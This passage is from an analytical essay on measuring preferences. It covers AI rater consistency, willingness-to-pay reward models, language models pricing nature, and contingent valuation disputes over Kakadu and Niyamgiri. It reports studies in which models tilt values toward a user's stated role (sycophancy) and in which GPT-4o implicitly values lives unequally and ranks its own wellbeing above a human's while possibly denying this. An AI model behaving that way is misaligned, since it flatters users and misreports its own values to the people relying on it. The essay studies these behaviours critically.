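The averages for the four pairs that differed in substance all moved in the expected direction, but three moved by only about six points, whereas rewording the reactor request moved the average by 15. The Stirling post warns about this pattern, though it appeared in only one of the three pairs that were reworded without changing the substance. Individual scores varied more than the averages. Across those three pairs, people scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to one reactor request and 0 to the other.

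A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and that judgement is debatable for the reactor pair. One version mentions ignoring alarms, while the other asks how to maximise power output. A layperson could easily read the second as a more ordinary engineering question.

### Where the 18.6% comes from

The most striking claim by Ghafouri and colleagues is that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests and shifts the average rating by more than 13 points. For this calculation they did not use repeated or reworded questions. Three language models sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers calculated a ratio for each rater on each theme with at least five requests:

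$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of the rater's scores, drawn at random}}$$

If the ratio is near 1, the rater's scores within the theme vary about as much as a few of that person's scores picked at random. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

However, this measure can make a discriminating rater look inconsistent. Suppose five requests about privacy range from mild to serious. In order of seriousness, one rater scores them 90, 95, 90, 100 and 95, and another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The variances are 14 and 800. If random sets of five scores have an average variance of 900 for both raters, the first rater's ratio is close to 0 and the second's is close to 1, though the second may have the more finely graded views. Li and colleagues deliberately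 chose requests with different degrees of harm, so this could well have happened in their study. It may also help explain why raters with low ratios gave higher harm ratings, since scores that are all near the maximum can't vary much.

Ghafouri and colleagues then split the raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. The overall average lies about midway between the two halves' averages, so dropping the less consistent half would raise it by only about half that much.

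For the verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took the majority view, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Panels from the more consistent half disagreed with panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests, so removing the less consistent raters changed 11% of the verdicts. Panels from the less consistent half disagreed on 11 requests, and the published 18.6% appears to be the sum, 28 out of 150. Some of the 17 verdicts would probably have changed if half the raters had been dropped at random, because PluriHarms contains many borderline requests, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The effect is probably real, but it is smaller and less clearly due to inconsistency than the published figure suggests.

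### What unstable choices can still tell

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many AI comparisons involve a clear difference in quality, and they expect people's preferences to be stable in those cases. They also acknowledge that they used judgement to sort answers into categories, and that a non-attitude can look exactly like a very unstable preference. They leave open the question developers would most want answered, which is whether filtering or down-weighting raters would produce a better reward model.

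Defenders of current practice reply that the Bradley–Terry formula does not require people to choose the same response every time. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept part of this reply. They agree that someone who would pick response A three times out of four has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible.

A small retest suggests that many unstable choices are of this kind. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of AI assistants that remember their users, ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had originally called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". If ties are left aside, a person who picks A with probability p each time gives the same answer twice with probability

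$$p^2 + (1 - p)^2$$

which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. The retest result is therefore what one would expect from people who lean four to one towards one of the responses, and a reward model can learn from a lean of that size. The researchers still chose to train and test their own model only on the "much better" judgements.

This defence works for random variation, which averages out over many ratings. It fails when something irrelevant pushes many people in the same direction, as the $30 starting price did in Alaska. If raters find a request less alarming because it uses engineering vocabulary, collecting more ratings will only make the mistake look better established. Developers can estimate each rater's reliability, but that does not help much if the wording influences reliable raters too.

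### Asking raters what they would pay

A choice between two responses, even a stable one, doesn't show how much the difference matters to the rater. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tried to measure this by asking raters for their willingness to pay, a method they took directly from economics.

In their example, model A corrects a critical medical error on one request, while model B gives slightly better answers to two others. Model B wins two comparisons out of three. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each of the other improvements 0.2, model A is ahead by 100 to 0.4.

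They prove that no training method that relies only on such comparisons can always find the best model. Suppose two models differ on two requests, with the first giving the better medical answer and the second giving the better-spelled letter. Two developers agree about which answer is better in each case, but one cares more about medicine and the other about spelling. Their comparisons are identical, so any method will select the same model for both, and one developer will get the wrong model.

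Whitfill and Slocum argue that the Bradley–Terry formula can fail to capture strength of preference even when it is known how often people choose each response. Nearly everyone would choose the text without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would choose the safe medical advice, so the formula would assign both improvements the same large gap. Most datasets also lack these frequencies because they contain only one judgement of each pair.

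They hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, at about $15 an hour, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The labellers ranked two AI responses and then stated the most they would be happy to pay to get the better one. In a variant of the task, they valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement set at 1, and the published dataset mixes both kinds of answer. By the labellers' own account, naming an amount made each judgement take only 6 to 10% longer. Training then minimises the sum, over all judgements, of

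$$\left(r(x, y') - r(x, y) - w\right)^2$$

where x is the request, y the worse response, y′ the better one, r the score and w the stated payment. If a labeller would pay 5 and the two scores currently differ by 3, the error is 4, and training widens the gap.

In a first experiment, people gave choices and payments for three requests, then said which of two models that differed only on those requests they preferred overall. The payment-based method identified the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and the standard choice-based method in 83%. Whitfill and Slocum then used the full dataset to train a small language model by each method.

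| Test | Choices only | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response in new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

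As the theory predicts, the model trained on payments got about as many pairs right overall, but more of the important ones and fewer of the stylistic ones. Its Arena-Hard score was two percentage points higher, a relative improvement of 55%. Tests of knowledge and truthfulness showed hardly any difference. The results also depended on a setting that controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. On the unweighted test, the payment method was 15 points ahead at one value of the setting and level at another. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for this experiment, so the results are encouraging but not conclusive.

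### Old survey faults in the new dataset

Whitfill and Slocum cite Carson and Hanemann in support of willingness to pay, but they do not cite the critics Diamond and Hausman. Some of the critics' objections apply more than others.

The labellers stated what they would pay for a better response, but none of them had to pay it. Whitfill and Slocum reply that stated and real payments usually differ little. They also have a defence that the Alaska team lacked. If every labeller overstated every payment by a third, the scores would all rise in proportion and the same model would still come out best. Uneven exaggeration would be a problem, for instance if labellers named generous sums for medical safety because it felt right. The labellers were also pricing answers they didn't need, to questions other people had asked. And they had to name a sum, which the NOAA panel had advised against.

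To make the labellers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's answers. This stops a wealthy labeller from counting for more, a problem in environmental surveys, but it also erases real differences in how much people care. Because each training example went to only one labeller, the result also depends on what else that person saw. A medical correction valued at $100 becomes 10 if the labeller's amounts have a standard deviation of $10, but only 2 if the labeller saw many serious cases and the standard deviation is $50. Rescaling is mathematically valid for a single person's preferences, and Whitfill and Slocum say that their theory concerns only the developer's preference. It does not show how to combine five people's preferences. In a small set of examples that several labellers judged, they agreed about 67% of the time.

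The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that $100 represents a hundred times as much benefit as $1. This is a reasonable approximation for small sums. It is least plausible for the dangerous errors that motivated the study, because a labeller earning $15 an hour can't offer much for anything, however important it is.

Whitfill and Slocum report no scope test. They could have asked some labellers to value correcting one wrong dosage in an answer, and others to value correcting three. They do show one example with a high payment and one with a low payment, and the difference makes sense. In the high-payment example, the worse response was just the error message "#NAME?". In the low-payment example, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" adequately. But two sensible examples are a much weaker check than a scope test.

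The experiment with three requests comes closer to the adding-up test that Diamond and Hausman demanded. Training adds up values across requests, which makes sense only if the separate payments can be summed, and the embedding effect gave economists reason to doubt that they can. The 90% success rate suggests that the sums usually identify the right model. But the same people supplied the payments and the overall verdict, so they could have made one fit the other. The test also checks only which model wins, not by how much.

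### Learning from instructions or from choices

Economists have often trusted what people do over what they say. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested which gives an AI agent more information about a person. American adults chose between two lotteries 13 times, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict a participant's later choices from the earlier choices alone, and another tried to predict them from the instructions alone. A participant's bonus could depend on any of these decisions, so people had a reason to choose carefully and to write useful instructions.

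Across 267 participants, the agent given a participant's choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent given the participant's instructions was right 71% of the time. An agent with no information about the participant scored 65%, so the choices added nine points and the instructions six. Two well-selected choices were enough to match the instructions. When Claude turned a participant's choices into written instructions, an agent that followed them scored 73%, so instructions can convey most of the information in the choices, but people struggle to put it into words themselves. When the choice and instruction agents differed in accuracy, 56% of participants picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. The main results were similar with GPT-5.4.

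The three-point difference is statistically solid but small, and 28% of participants did better with instructions. The test favours choices because it treats a person's later choices as the truth about what they want. Lotteries are also unusually simple, involving only sums of money and probabilities. Even there, *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) reports that AI models do not learn risk aversion and disappointment aversion equally well from people's choices.

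The result does not validate the comparisons used to train language models, either. Ellis and Huang's participants chose for themselves with money at stake, whereas a rater who picks the better of two replies is usually not affected by either one. For some values, there are also no choices to learn from. An agent that knew only a person's purchases and trips would give no weight to a river that the person cares about but never visits.

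## Values carried beyond their source: the 1997 global estimate and language models that price nature

A careful valuation survey is slow and expensive. The Alaska team spent 18 months on its questionnaire alone, and officials deciding about another coast seldom have that long. They often borrow a figure measured elsewhere, a practice called *value transfer* or benefit transfer. A language model that puts a price on a forest does something similar. It uses text that particular people wrote to produce a figure for a place and a population those people may never have considered. This comparison is an inference from how the two methods work, but it is useful because economists have measured how far off borrowed values can be.

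### Pricing the whole planet

The most ambitious value transfer appeared in *Nature* in May 1997, when Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues, in *The value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital*, priced what all the world's ecosystems do for people in a year. The thirteen authors did much of the work in a one-week workshop in California, drawing on more than 100 earlier studies. They divided the Earth's surface into 16 types, such as estuary and tropical forest, and the benefits into 17 services, such as pollination, flood control and recreation. For each service in each type of ecosystem they averaged the available estimates in dollars per hectare. Then they multiplied by area and added everything up:

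$$V = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_i \, v_{ij}$$

where A is the area of ecosystem type i and v is the yearly value per hectare of service j in that type. Tropical forest came to $2,007 a hectare, for example, and there were 1.9 billion hectares of it, which makes $3.8 trillion a year.

The total was $33 trillion a year in 1994 dollars, with a range from $16 trillion to $54 trillion. Nutrient cycling alone accounted for $17 trillion, and removing it leaves roughly the lower end of the range. Desert, tundra and ice added nothing to the total because nobody had valued them. The paper put the total at 1.8 times the world's gross national product, but its figure for the world economy was seven years out of date. *The value of ecosystem services* (Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues, 1998), a reply to critics, corrected that figure from $18 trillion to about $25 trillion, which lowers the ratio to 1.3.

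*Changes in the global value of ecosystem services* (Costanza, de Groot and colleagues, 2014) kept the 1997 estimate's method and replaced the data. The new total for 2011 was $125 trillion, or $145 trillion if the areas had stayed as they were in 1997. The original total was $46 trillion in the same 2007 dollars.

| Yearly value per hectare (2007 dollars) | 1997 estimate | 2014 revision |
|---|---|---|
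| Open ocean | $348 | $660 |
| Tropical forest | $2,769 | $5,382 |
| Swamps and floodplains | $27,021 | $25,681 |
| Tidal marsh and mangroves | $13,786 | $193,843 |
| Coral reefs | $8,384 | $352,249 |

The estimated value of a hectare of reef rose 42-fold in 14 years. Costanza and colleagues attribute most of the increase to new studies, which for reefs covered storm protection, erosion and recreation. They had predicted that more research would raise the total, and the values for swamps, already well studied by 1997, hardly changed. So the total partly reflects how much valuation research exists. The amount of research also affects estimates of loss. In the revision, Costanza and colleagues estimate that changes in land use between 1997 and 2011 cost the world $4.3 trillion a year at the old values per hectare and $20.2 trillion at the new ones. More than half of the larger figure comes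 from coral reefs.

The estimates behind the averages also vary widely. Those for reefs ran from about $37,000 to $2.1 million a hectare. For tidal marshes and mangroves, the median estimates for each service add up to $12,163 a hectare, while the averages add up to $193,845. Using the medians would have reduced the contribution of the world's marshes and mangroves from $24.8 trillion, a fifth of the global total, to about $1.6 trillion. Multiplying an average by area works if the places studied are typical, but a mangrove forest protects houses from storms only where there are houses. Costanza and colleagues stress that ecosystems provide no benefits without people nearby. In a statistical analysis of inland wetlands, the value depended on the size of the site, the country's income and population, the presence of other wetlands, and the valuation method. There were too few studies of the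 other ecosystem types to make such adjustments, so the global average was used for them.

### Small changes and the loss of everything

Most valuation studies estimate the value of a small change, and critics objected that these values cannot be added up to price the whole. Suppose a valley has 100 hectares of wetland, and its residents would pay only $1,000 to keep any one hectare, because the other 99 would still absorb the floods. If only one hectare were left, they would pay far more to keep it. Multiplying $1,000 by 100 therefore gives far too low a value for the whole wetland.

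The 1997 paper concedes much of this. It describes the total value of ecosystems to the economy as in one sense infinite, since no economy could run without them. It also assumes that there are no thresholds beyond which an ecosystem collapses, though its authors thought this almost certainly false. Another group of ecologists and economists met in 1998 and published a joint article in *Science*. One of them wrote in Times Higher Education that a total for something as big as the world's ecosystems is unhelpful, and that valuation should concentrate on the predicted consequences of policy options. The philosopher Mark Sagoff objects in *On the Economic Value of Ecosystem Services* (2008) that markets already price such services, often at zero. That can be a correct price for a little more of something abundant, even if losing the whole supply would cause enormous losses.

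Costanza and colleagues replied in 1998 that national accounts do the same thing. Statisticians multiply the price of wheat by the quantity sold, and nobody objects that people would starve without agriculture. This is a fair defense of the arithmetic, but it also limits what the $33 trillion can mean. Agriculture's share of national income doesn't measure what people would lose if they had no food, so the $33 trillion doesn't measure what they would lose if they had no ecosystems. Other critics argued that the value of ecosystems cannot exceed world income, since people can't pay more than they have. Costanza and colleagues answered in 2014 that many of their figures don't measure willingness to pay. Some measure the damage an ecosystem prevents or the cost of replacing it, and much of the benefit is never bought or sold.

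The 2014 paper defends the original estimate mainly as a way to raise awareness, with no particular decision in mind, and says that this purpose needs only low precision. The estimate did draw attention, but the 1997 paper had also recommended using its figures in project appraisal, where officials weigh the ecosystem lost against the benefits of a dam or a road. An official would use the value per hectare, and an error in it could determine whether the project goes ahead.

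### How large the errors are

Researchers can test a value transfer by also running a survey at the second place and comparing the result with the transferred value. If a lake in one county is worth $100 to a household, and a survey at a second lake gives $72, borrowing the first figure would overstate the second by 39%. Kaul, Boyle and colleagues, in *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?*, collected 1,071 errors from 31 studies and found that the median was also 39%, counting overestimates and underestimates alike. Transferring a formula that adjusts for local conditions worked better than transferring a single number.

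An estimate with an error of that size might be acceptable when a project's benefits are ten times its costs, but useless when they are close. In a global sum, errors partly cancel unless they all go in the same direction, as they might if researchers have mostly studied reefs and marshes near people.

Income is one local condition that an analyst can adjust for. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2024), in *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital*, compared average income with average willingness to pay in 402 contingent valuation studies. They estimate that when income is 10% higher, willingness to pay is about 8% higher, an *income elasticity* of 0.8, with a margin of error from roughly 0.6 to 1.0. If that holds over the whole range, a value of $30 measured in one country becomes about $10 in a country with a quarter of the income:

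$$30 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{0.8} \approx 10$$

The adjustment should make the transferred figure a better prediction of what a local survey would find. It also includes the effect of poverty in the result, so a wetland in the poorer country counts for a third as much, even if people there depend on it more.

Values go out of date as well. Drupp and colleagues calculate that ecosystem services become about 2.2% more valuable each year relative to ordinary goods, because incomes grow while nature becomes scarcer. The World Bank's accounts of national wealth had held the value of a hectare of forest constant. Allowing for this trend over a century would raise the value of forests' non-timber services by 57%.

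### From choices to a price

A choice experiment can produce a price without anybody naming one. Respondents choose, say, between two plans for a forest that differ in how much habitat they protect and in what they cost the household. The researcher assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, except that each plan's score is made up of so many points for each unit of habitat and so many for each unit of money. The researcher finds the points, called *coefficients*, that best fit the choices, and calculates

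$$\text{willingness to pay} = -\frac{\text{coefficient on the feature}}{\text{coefficient on price}}$$

If an extra unit of habitat adds 0.6 to the score and an extra unit of money subtracts 0.03, then 20 units of money cancel out one unit of habitat (0.6 / 0.03 = 20). The price coefficient is negative because people prefer to pay less, and the minus sign in the formula makes the result positive.

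Random inconsistency does little harm here. If people answer more erratically, both coefficients shrink in proportion, and 0.3 divided by 0.015 is still 20. A price coefficient too close to zero is more dangerous because it inflates the estimate. If respondents hardly notice the cost, and the price coefficient is only −0.003, the same 0.6 gives 200. A very high willingness to pay can therefore mean that people care a great deal about the forest, or that the money did not feel real to them. Hypothetical payments always carry this risk, including those a language model chooses, since the model has no money to lose.

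### Three models and 21 countries

Choice experiments are easy to give to a language model, because the model only has to pick an option. *Does artificial intelligence care about nature more than we do?* summarises a study in which Jaung did this; the journal *Technological Forecasting & Social Change* has accepted the full paper. Jaung collected published choice experiments with human respondents from 21 countries, covering goods such as forests, clean air, wildlife habitat and waste reduction. He then gave the same scenarios to three open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and calculated the willingness to pay implied by their choices.

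The models' choices implied higher values for nature than people's did, across countries and goods. The difference was especially marked for existence value and for the wish to leave something to later generations. The three models also differed from one another. The summary gives the direction of the gap but not its size, and it does not separate the two coefficients, so it is unclear whether the models gave more weight to habitat or less to cost. The models are also old by late-2026 standards.

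The gap was largest in comparison with Western respondents. Jaung suggests that the training data reflect the nature-centred views common in wealthier societies. This seems inconsistent with the result, since a model that had absorbed Western values should be closest to Western respondents. The explanation could still hold if the models learned from what people in rich countries write about nature, which may show much more concern for it than their willingness to pay does. For example, a person can sincerely write that a species is priceless and still vote against a $60 tax to protect it.

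Jaung sees some advantage in a model whose advice favours conservation, because people under short-term pressure may underinvest in nature, but also warns about who would bear the losses. Closing a fishing ground, for example, may restore the ecosystem but ruin the families who fish there. If officials in a poor country relied on a model's figures, they would be applying a value from elsewhere without the local survey that could have shown it to be wrong.

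### Thirty-one models and the German public

A broader study, *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026), covered attitudes as well as prices. It put questions from Germany's official survey of environmental awareness to 31 models and compared their answers with those of 2,552 adults surveyed in 2024. Seven statements measured emotional concern, such as anger that Germany is missing its climate targets. Ten measured beliefs, such as whether growth has natural limits. Each set gives a score from 0 to 10.

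Nineteen of the 31 models scored above the German average on both scales, and four scored below it on both. Neither the developer's country nor the model's size made a systematic difference. Most models were greener than the average German but not extreme, since 22 fell within a band that the researchers say covers 68% of the population.

When Kunkel and colleagues asked about the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, most models answered between €50 and €200, well below the German Environment Agency's damage estimate of €300. Eleven gave answers close to the price of European emission permits, so they may have been repeating a familiar market price. Willingness to pay was only weakly related to the attitude scores. Asked how much to invest in preserving ecosystems, the same model could change its answer by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question asked for billions or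 trillions, a larger wording effect than any human survey produced in the earlier disputes. The researchers therefore warn against reading much into the payment answers, and suspect that models handle large numbers badly.

They also tested whether context changes the attitude scores of three models. In one version, the prompt assigned the model a role ("You are a CFO"), and in the other, the user claimed the role ("I am a CFO"). Both versions used the same six professional roles. In a third test, the prompt named one of five attitude groups found among real Germans, such as the "committed" or the "populist opposition", and the researchers measured how far the model's scores were from that group's actual scores. All the figures are average distances on a plane whose axes are the two 0–10 scales.

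| Model | Shift when given a role | Shift when the user states a role | Distance from the real group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 | 1.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 2.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 2.29 |

A shift of nearly two points is large, since the 31 models all scored between about 6 and 10 by default. An employee of an environmental charity and an economic liberal who ask the same model about the same policy may get noticeably different values, each tilted towards the user's own. This tendency, which researchers call *sycophancy*, makes the default score a poor guide to what a model will tell any particular user.

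### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make a much stronger claim, that large models have coherent value systems of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders. From the choices they estimated an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each event, using a relative of the Bradley–Terry formula:

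$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the bell curve. A good fit means that a single ranking explains most of the choices.

The fit improved as models grew, a pattern that random answers would not produce. Circular preferences, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% in the largest models. These models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible outcomes. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

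The exchange rates attracted most notice. For a good X, such as lives saved in one country, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number N and fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

"Utility Engineering" treats two quantities as worth the same when their utilities are equal, and calculates from this that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Yet the model may deny valuing one nationality above another when asked directly.

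The logarithm makes such ratios sensitive to the coefficient a, which measures how much the model's choices respond to the number of lives and so is in effect a scope test. If a is 1 for both countries, a tenfold exchange rate requires a gap of 2.3 in utility, because e to the power 2.3 is about 10. If a is 0.2, a gap of 0.46 is enough. If the model's choices barely differ between 10 lives and 100, a faint preference between countries produces a very large exchange rate, just as a respondent who ignores the price appears to place a very high value on the forest. The bias may still be real, but "ten to one" is probably a misleading measure of its strength.

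These preferences may also be unstable. The forced choice does not let a model call two lives equal. Showing each pair in both orders cancels out a bias toward the first option, but a model that always picks the first then looks indifferent, when it may not have weighed the options at all. Kunkel and colleagues dropped three models from their study because the order of the options changed the answers, and found that a line about the user could shift attitudes in the models they kept. Mazeika and colleagues have good evidence that answers to one type of question are coherent. As with the repeated Alaska survey, that does not rule out a different, equally coherent set of answers when the question or the assigned role changes.

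### Models in place of survey respondents

A model can answer a questionnaire in seconds for almost nothing, which tempts researchers to use simulated respondents instead of people. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to correct values they disliked, using a "citizen assembly" as the target. The assembly's members were simulated from profiles in US census data, and no real citizens took part. The researchers report that the model showed less political bias afterwards.

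Simulated respondents are most accurate on broad averages. Qi and colleagues (2025), cited by Kunkel and colleagues, found substantial agreement between people and models on pro-environmental values. The models Kunkel and colleagues tested mostly fell within the ordinary range of German opinion, but this is a lenient standard, because about the same share of Germans fall within that range. Information about the individual also improves accuracy, at least for choices as simple as those in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment.

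They do worse at estimating how groups differ. The three models in the German study missed the real attitude groups by about two points on average. When the researchers assigned them the role of someone opposed to environmental policy, their answers showed less concern but sometimes kept the beliefs that go with concern. Valuation surveys also depend on the spread of opinion within a group. The Alaska estimates, for example, relied on how many households would still vote for the plan at the highest price. A model set to give its most probable answer, as in the German study, returns the same vote every time, so asking it a thousand times does not produce a sample. Asking many models does not produce one either, if Mazeika and colleagues are right that large models' preferences become more alike as the models grow.

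Prices are the weakest area. Jaung's models differed from human respondents in a consistent direction, which a larger simulated sample would not correct, and in the German study, answers depended on the unit of money in the question. A simulated survey might still be useful for finding confusing questions before people see them. Its values should have to pass the test economists already apply to borrowed figures, a comparison with a survey of the people concerned. The median error of 39% is not a demanding target, but a model that could reliably beat it for a population absent from its comparison data would be at least as good as much current practice.

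## Two mines on sacred land: Coronation Hill and Niyamgiri

Valuation surveys rest on the assumption that people can put a monetary value on a place if asked carefully enough. At Coronation Hill in northern Australia and in the Niyamgiri hills of eastern India, the people with the closest ties to the land would not treat it as something money could replace. Economists and judges produced monetary figures anyway. Each government eventually stopped the mine, largely for reasons the figures did not cover.

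### Fifty times the worth of the mine

Coronation Hill lay in the Conservation Zone, which the Australian government had kept out of the surrounding Kakadu National Park so that mining there remained possible. A group of companies wanted to dig away much of the hill for gold, platinum and palladium. In April 1990 Bob Hawke's government referred the question to the new Resource Assessment Commission, which reported a year later. The Commission estimated that the mine would bring in more than A$500 million over 12 years, but that its net benefit to the country, discounted at 8% a year, would be only A$82 million (Hamilton 1996, *Mining in Kakadu*).

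The Commission also surveyed Australians about what they would pay to keep mining out of the zone. Nobody yet knew how much harm a mine would do, so the designers wrote two scenarios. *Valuing the Preservation of Australia's Kakadu Conservation Zone* (Carson, Wilks and Imber, 1994) describes how some respondents received the environmentalists' account of the damage and others the mining industry's milder one. Each person answered two yes-or-no questions at different prices, as in Alaska. The data file described in R Documentation's *Willingness to Pay for the Preservation of the Kakadu National Park* contains 1,827 responses. *Protection for Profit* (Driml, 1994) gives the median respondent's willingness to pay as $123.80 a year for ten years to prevent the major damage, and $52.80 a year to prevent the minor damage.

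The Commission thought the minor scenario more likely. Across the population, $52.80 each comes to $647 million a year. Driml sets this beside the mine's $82 million, but one figure is yearly and the other is a total. Discounting ten yearly payments at the same 8% makes them comparable:

$$647 \times \frac{1 - 1.08^{-10}}{0.08} \approx 4{,}340$$

That is $4.3 billion, more than fifty times the value of the mine. The total would exceed the mine's value even if the typical adult were willing to pay only about $1 a year.

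Critics immediately attacked the result. Brunton (1991) made one of the main complaints in the title of *Will play money drive out the real money?* Other critics said that respondents had misunderstood the scenarios and priced the protection of Kakadu as a whole, another instance of the embedding problem. Driml replies that $647 million a year would then be a reasonable value for the whole park. The commissioners published the survey but left it out of their economic assessment because they accepted that its values were "most probably too high".

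They may well have been right, but the values would have to be more than fifty times too high to change the outcome. A more serious doubt is whether the answers were prices at all. Blamey reanalysed the survey in *Citizens, consumers and contingent valuation* and argues that people often use such questions to express their principles, partly because they know that a single questionnaire won't decide the outcome. If so, $52.80 is closer to a vote against mining in national parks than to a price, and applying a correction factor would not make it a price.

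### The custodians of Guratba

The Jawoyn people call the hill Guratba and regard it as a resting place of Bula, an ancestral being of the Creation era. It had been a registered sacred site since 1985, and some Jawoyn expected catastrophe if anyone disturbed Bula. The Commission concluded that a single well-managed mine would have "a very small impact" on the zone's known wildlife, archaeology and tourism. It also concluded that mining would go against the wishes of the senior Jawoyn men and make it harder for the Jawoyn to sustain important religious beliefs and practices. In 1991 the government banned mining there, chiefly because of its likely effect on about 300 people. Hamilton writes that the decision depended on the Commission's conclusion about the Jawoyn.

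Those 300 people could hardly affect the survey's result. A random national sample of 1,800 adults would most likely include none of them. If each had offered $10,000 a year, the national total would have risen by less than 0.5 per cent.

The mining companies and their supporters attacked the Jawoyn's beliefs. They argued that the Jawoyn had attached Bula to the area within the previous ten years to claim land, and that the Bula cult was a relic, not a living religion. It is hard to see how both could be true. The Australian Mining Industry Council complained that the Commission had not proposed ways of "educating the Jawoyn on the fallacy of some of their mythological beliefs".

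A better objection was that two of the three senior custodians had apparently supported the mine on earlier occasions. The Commission examined the circumstances and decided that the earlier statements did not weaken the men's present opposition. The Jawoyn Association explained that saying no is impolite in Aboriginal society, so nobody does it lightly. Years before, the chairman of the Northern Land Council, which represents Aboriginal landowners, had told another inquiry that a group may say yes, then say no after more discussion, and reach its final answer years after the first talks. Researchers who ask such a group the same question twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for AI raters, might conclude that it has no real preference when it is still forming one.

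Even the Jawoyn who wanted the mine agreed that the three custodians, Peter Jatbula, Sandy Barraway and Nipper Brown Daypilama, had the primary right to speak about it. The Commission thought that most Jawoyn would have voted against mining, but held that authority over religious sites belongs to the recognised custodians. Even a perfectly accurate poll of the Jawoyn would therefore have been wrong to count everyone's view equally.

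The national survey's attitude questions may have had more influence than its prices. In the survey, 57% agreed and 20% disagreed that the importance of places like Kakadu to local Aboriginal people should be a major factor in deciding how to use them. Hamilton reports that Hawke knew these results well. The mining executive Hugh Morgan compared the ban to the fall of Singapore in 1942. The industry warned that investors would leave, but spending on mineral exploration in Australia rose in the following years.

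### Twelve villages in Odisha

The Dongria Kondh, an Indigenous people of the Indian state of Odisha, worship the deity Niyam Raja, whose seat is the top of the Niyamgiri hills. The hilltop also contains bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Sterlite, a subsidiary of the British company Vedanta, and the state-owned Orissa Mining Corporation wanted to mine it for Vedanta's refinery at nearby Lanjigarh. They needed about 660 hectares of forest, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Orissa Mining Corporation Ltd. Versus Ministry of Environment & Forest & Others*.

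The same court had set financial terms for the project in 2007. In 2008, after Sterlite accepted them, the court let the project go forward to the next stage of approval. Each year the company was to spend 5% of the project's pre-tax profit or 100 million rupees (about $2.4 million at the time), whichever was more, on developing the local area. It would also pay 550 million rupees for the forest, 505 million for a wildlife plan and 122 million for tribal development. The forest payment was based on a national schedule of charges per hectare, which is a form of value transfer. None of the payments was for the loss of a place of worship, and it is unclear who could have accepted such a payment.

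In August 2010 the environment ministry refused permission. Amnesty International's *India* (2013) attributes the refusal to extensive violations of forest and environmental law and of the rights of the Dongria Kondh and other communities in the hills. The mining corporation challenged the refusal, and the Supreme Court ruled on 18 April 2013. *Supreme Court Judgment on Vedanta Case* (2013), a briefing note on the ruling, says the judges read religious freedom, the constitution's protections for tribes and the Forest Rights Act as a single set of protections. They sent the question to the *gram sabhas*, assemblies of all the adults in a village. Down To Earth's *Gram sabha to be consulted on Vedanta's mining project, says SC* reports that the assemblies had three months to decide, with a judicial officer present. The court told the companies and both levels of government not to influence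 them. Odisha TV's *Gram Sabha to decide bauxite mining in Niyamgiri within 3-months* adds that villagers could raise cultural and religious claims as well as claims to land, including new ones.

The ministry would make the final decision based on what the village assemblies said, although Amnesty International announced that the communities would make it. In July and August 2013 the state held assemblies in twelve villages, though campaigners had wanted many more, and all twelve rejected the mine. The ministry issued its final refusal in January 2014. In 2016 the Supreme Court rejected the mining corporation's attempt to have the villages asked again.

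Some villagers might have voted differently in private, so the unanimous public votes don't prove that every villager opposed the mine. Still, nobody had mined the hilltop ten years after the ruling, when Down To Earth's *Niyamgiri* called the case a textbook example of free, prior and informed consent. The refinery has kept running on bauxite from elsewhere. In 2023 Vedanta won the rights to another deposit in Odisha, at Sijimali, where some villagers also object, so sparing Niyamgiri may shift some of the harm to other communities.

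### What analysts do with a refusal

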